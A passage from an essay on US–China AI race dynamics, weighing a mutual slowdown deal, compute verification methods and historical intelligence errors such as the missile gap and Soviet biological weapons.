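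It is unclear whether the dialogue met by November as promised. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come and that neither government had said who would staff the channel. Trump and Xi met two days later. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", and that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. It mentions no separate session of the dialogue. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026), the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

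Xi gave up nothing by saying what he did, and an incident channel doesn't slow AI development. Still, the record doesn't show China refusing a joint slowdown, because the American government has never offered one, so people who say that China would refuse are making a prediction. In public, Trump has been at least as hostile to shared limits as Xi has.

### Would China accept second place?

A slowdown that binds both countries equally preserves the American lead, which appeals to an American senator but is a problem for a Chinese leader. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The obvious target is China's supply of American chips.

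The break-even formula from the game theory illustrates how this could work. Suppose a Chinese leader values losing the race safely at 0.3 (W = 0.7) and thinks a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1). All the numbers are invented.

| China's choice | Chance of finishing first | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race as now | 30% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Accept a deal that keeps China second | 0% | 5% | 0.24 |
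| Race after the United States cuts off chips | 15% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Accept a deal that leaves China some chance of catching up | 10% | 5% | 0.30 |

China would refuse the one-sided deal if it could otherwise keep racing as it does now, but would accept it if the alternative were racing without the chips. The last row shows that a concession could replace the threat, because China would prefer a deal that let it catch up a little to racing as it does now.

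The threat to cut off China's chips works only if the United States is willing to drop it, because China gains nothing by agreeing if it will lose the chips anyway. Amodei wants to negotiate with Beijing and also to keep export controls in place, which leaves the negotiators with less to offer. They could still promise not to tighten the controls further.

China can also make threats. An essay in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that it has reduced its dependence on the American market and has been willing to withhold critical minerals and magnets. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thinks Chinese controls on rare earths frightened the Trump administration into relaxing its technology policy. If so, Beijing may doubt that Washington would hold firm on chips. But Washington imposed new curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit,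 according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

Some hawks have the opposite worry, that China would sign too readily. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argues that Beijing strongly prefers arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat (NIPP, 2026). The institute says American companies would obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear treaties.

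If NIPP is right that China wants limits because it is behind, China would probably respond to an offer to negotiate. Whether the deal would be worth having depends on what inspectors could see. The Center for American Progress says an agreement requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can count hardware much more easily than ideas. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites and electricity records can reveal a site that large. Inspectors who know about a site don't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips are doing forbidden work and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one that is.

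They would also need to know what the chips had been doing. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could check the snapshots against it.

A complete halt to large training runs would be the easiest to verify. Pacing development is harder to verify because the data centres keep running and inspectors have to learn what the work is for. Amodei's proposed wait before a developer uses a new model to improve later ones would be harder still, since a model writing code for a customer looks much like one writing code to develop the next model. An evaluator inside the company could tell the difference, but neither government is likely to welcome the other's evaluators.

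Smuggling makes this worse, because inspectors can't account for chips if nobody knows how many China started with. Even without inspections, each side would learn something from regular talks. The former officials whom Chow quotes value these talks partly because Washington could learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Past governments have often known very little about their rivals' weapons programmes, and some have made large mistakes.

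### How reliable have such beliefs been?

#### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak.

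Germany largely dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb in 1942, when its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research to civilians. They never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project carried on. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have resigned because the project's original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan in August.

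For at least two years, the Americans mistakenly believed that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb. That doesn't mean they should not have built one, because it was worth a great deal of money to avoid even a small chance of Hitler having the only bomb. This is probably the best historical argument for racing against a rival whose plans are uncertain.

It fits AI less well, because the Manhattan Project was unlikely to destroy the world by accident. Its physicists calculated that an explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable calculation for loss of control. Americans also know far more about Chinese AI than they knew about German physics, since anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models. A mistake that large about what China can do today is unlikely, but a similar mistake about what its leaders intend is quite possible.

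The race also helped a different rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy.

The Americans' actions after November 1944 are perhaps more worrying than the original mistake. They had started the project because of a rival, but they continued it after finding out that the rival wasn't racing.

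#### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. American intelligence agencies disagreed about the size of the gap in their August 1960 estimates.

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 |
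|---|---|
| US Air Force, August 1960 | about 200 |
| CIA, August 1960 | about 150 |
| US Army and Navy, August 1960 | about 50 |
| Revised national estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Number at operational sites, as later established | 4 |

The Air Force, which wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles by a factor of about 50. Even the Army and Navy's estimate was more than ten times too high. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by the autumn of 1961, so the gap was in America's favour.

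The analysts had a fair idea of what Soviet factories could produce, and they assumed that the Soviet government would produce it. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this assumption by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to be a practical weapon, and the government built very few while it waited for a better one. American spy satellites, which returned their first photographs in August 1960, eventually showed how few missiles there were.

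The comparison with the missile gap holds best for the claim that China would use any opening, which is based on the same inference from what a rival could do to what it will do. The comparison is weaker on the size of the gap, because today's estimates of the American lead come mostly from tests of actual models, while the missile estimates came from guesswork about factories that few Americans had seen.

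The later history doesn't support the simpler lesson some people draw, that warnings about a rival are usually exaggerated. The Soviet Union built missiles much faster in the second half of the 1960s than American analysts expected, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Part of that build-up may have been a response to the 1,000 Minuteman missiles that the United States had already decided to deploy. If so, the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was racing helped to cause its later build-up.

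#### Soviet biological weapons

With biological weapons, the rival did cheat. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in sponsoring the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons. The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

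In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but could not prove it, and they did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

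Anyone who proposes an AI treaty has to deal with this case. The Soviet Union signed a ban, watched the United States disarm and took advantage, as NIPP expects China to do. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too, so American restraint failed to reassure them.

But the Convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. A large data centre is easier to find, but it may be just as hard to tell what it is being used for. An undeclared data centre is more like the giant radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defence. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which did provide for inspectors, the two countries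 destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. These cases count against NIPP's sweeping comparison with Soviet arms control, though the United States later accused Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty too and left it in 2019.

The Treaty of Versailles illustrates a different weakness, poor enforcement. The Allies knew about much of Germany's cheating in the 1920s but did little about it, and in 1935 Hitler was able to announce rearmament openly. Catching a Chinese violation would be of little use if Washington was not ready to respond.

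The Soviet programme also never gave the Soviet Union much of an advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could be deceived for 20 years without serious harm. A mistake like that would do much more damage if a secret AI project could produce a decisive lead within months. Someone who doubts that AI offers such a lead has less reason to be alarmed by the biological weapons case.

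Three famous cases suggest that a government with little access to its rival can easily err in either direction. They don't give us an error rate, since people remember the most dramatic mistakes.

### How the race story reached Washington

The idea of an AI race with China became common in Washington after 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used it to argue for policies that favoured them. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China. Transformer reports that Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won one worth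 $249 million.

The story of a race with China has also helped companies resist regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz financed a website for opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 proposals for a national AI plan.

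One claim was especially similar to the German case. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could not keep up without billions of dollars from the government. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Nine years later, there is no public evidence of such a project.

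Lobbying can't be the whole explanation. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, one speaker traces the change to the first Trump administration's strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, which described China as the only country able to displace the United States as the world's most influential country. The Biden administration kept that view. Officials who already saw China as the main rival could have concluded on their own, without hearing it from an AI company, that an important technology might matter in the contest.

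Transformer also has interests. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic, as the article discloses. The article still criticises Amodei's use of the race story, which is some evidence of independence.

#### Does the race have a finish line?

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition in AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which ended the space race. They also argue that any lead is temporary because knowledge leaks. OpenAI did not disclose the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

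They recognise exceptions. The United States and its allies have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also accept that recursive self-improvement could produce a lasting lead if each improvement sped up the next, but they expect diminishing returns.

Much of the argument depends on that expectation, which seemed safer when Arbel and Tokson published in May 2026 than it did after METR's November findings on faster progress. Even in a contest without a finish line, being ahead can matter a great deal at certain moments, as with undiscovered security flaws. Arbel and Tokson are more convincing when they say that a lead over China is one benefit among others, which a government still has to weigh.

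Their other main worry is that talk of a race is self-fulfilling, because each country takes the other's haste as proof that it must hurry. There is a little evidence for this from China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant there said that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but we would expect it if hawks in each country were making the other country's hawks more persuasive.

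#### Interested speakers who may be right

A company's claim that China is racing is almost no evidence if the company profits from making it, though the claim may still be true. Suppose an executive seeking government contracts would be 95% likely to say China was racing if it was, and 90% likely to say so if it wasn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that China was racing should raise that to only about 51% after hearing the executive say so.

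The case then rests on evidence that other people can check. The Air Force had a motive to exaggerate Soviet missile numbers, and satellite photographs eventually showed that it had. Szilard had no such motive, but he was still wrong about Germany. Anthropic would benefit from tighter chip controls, but its claim that China makes few advanced chips can be checked against production figures. Outsiders can also test how far behind Chinese models are. They have no comparable way to test what the Chinese government would do if American developers slowed down, so an executive's confidence on that point deserves much less weight.
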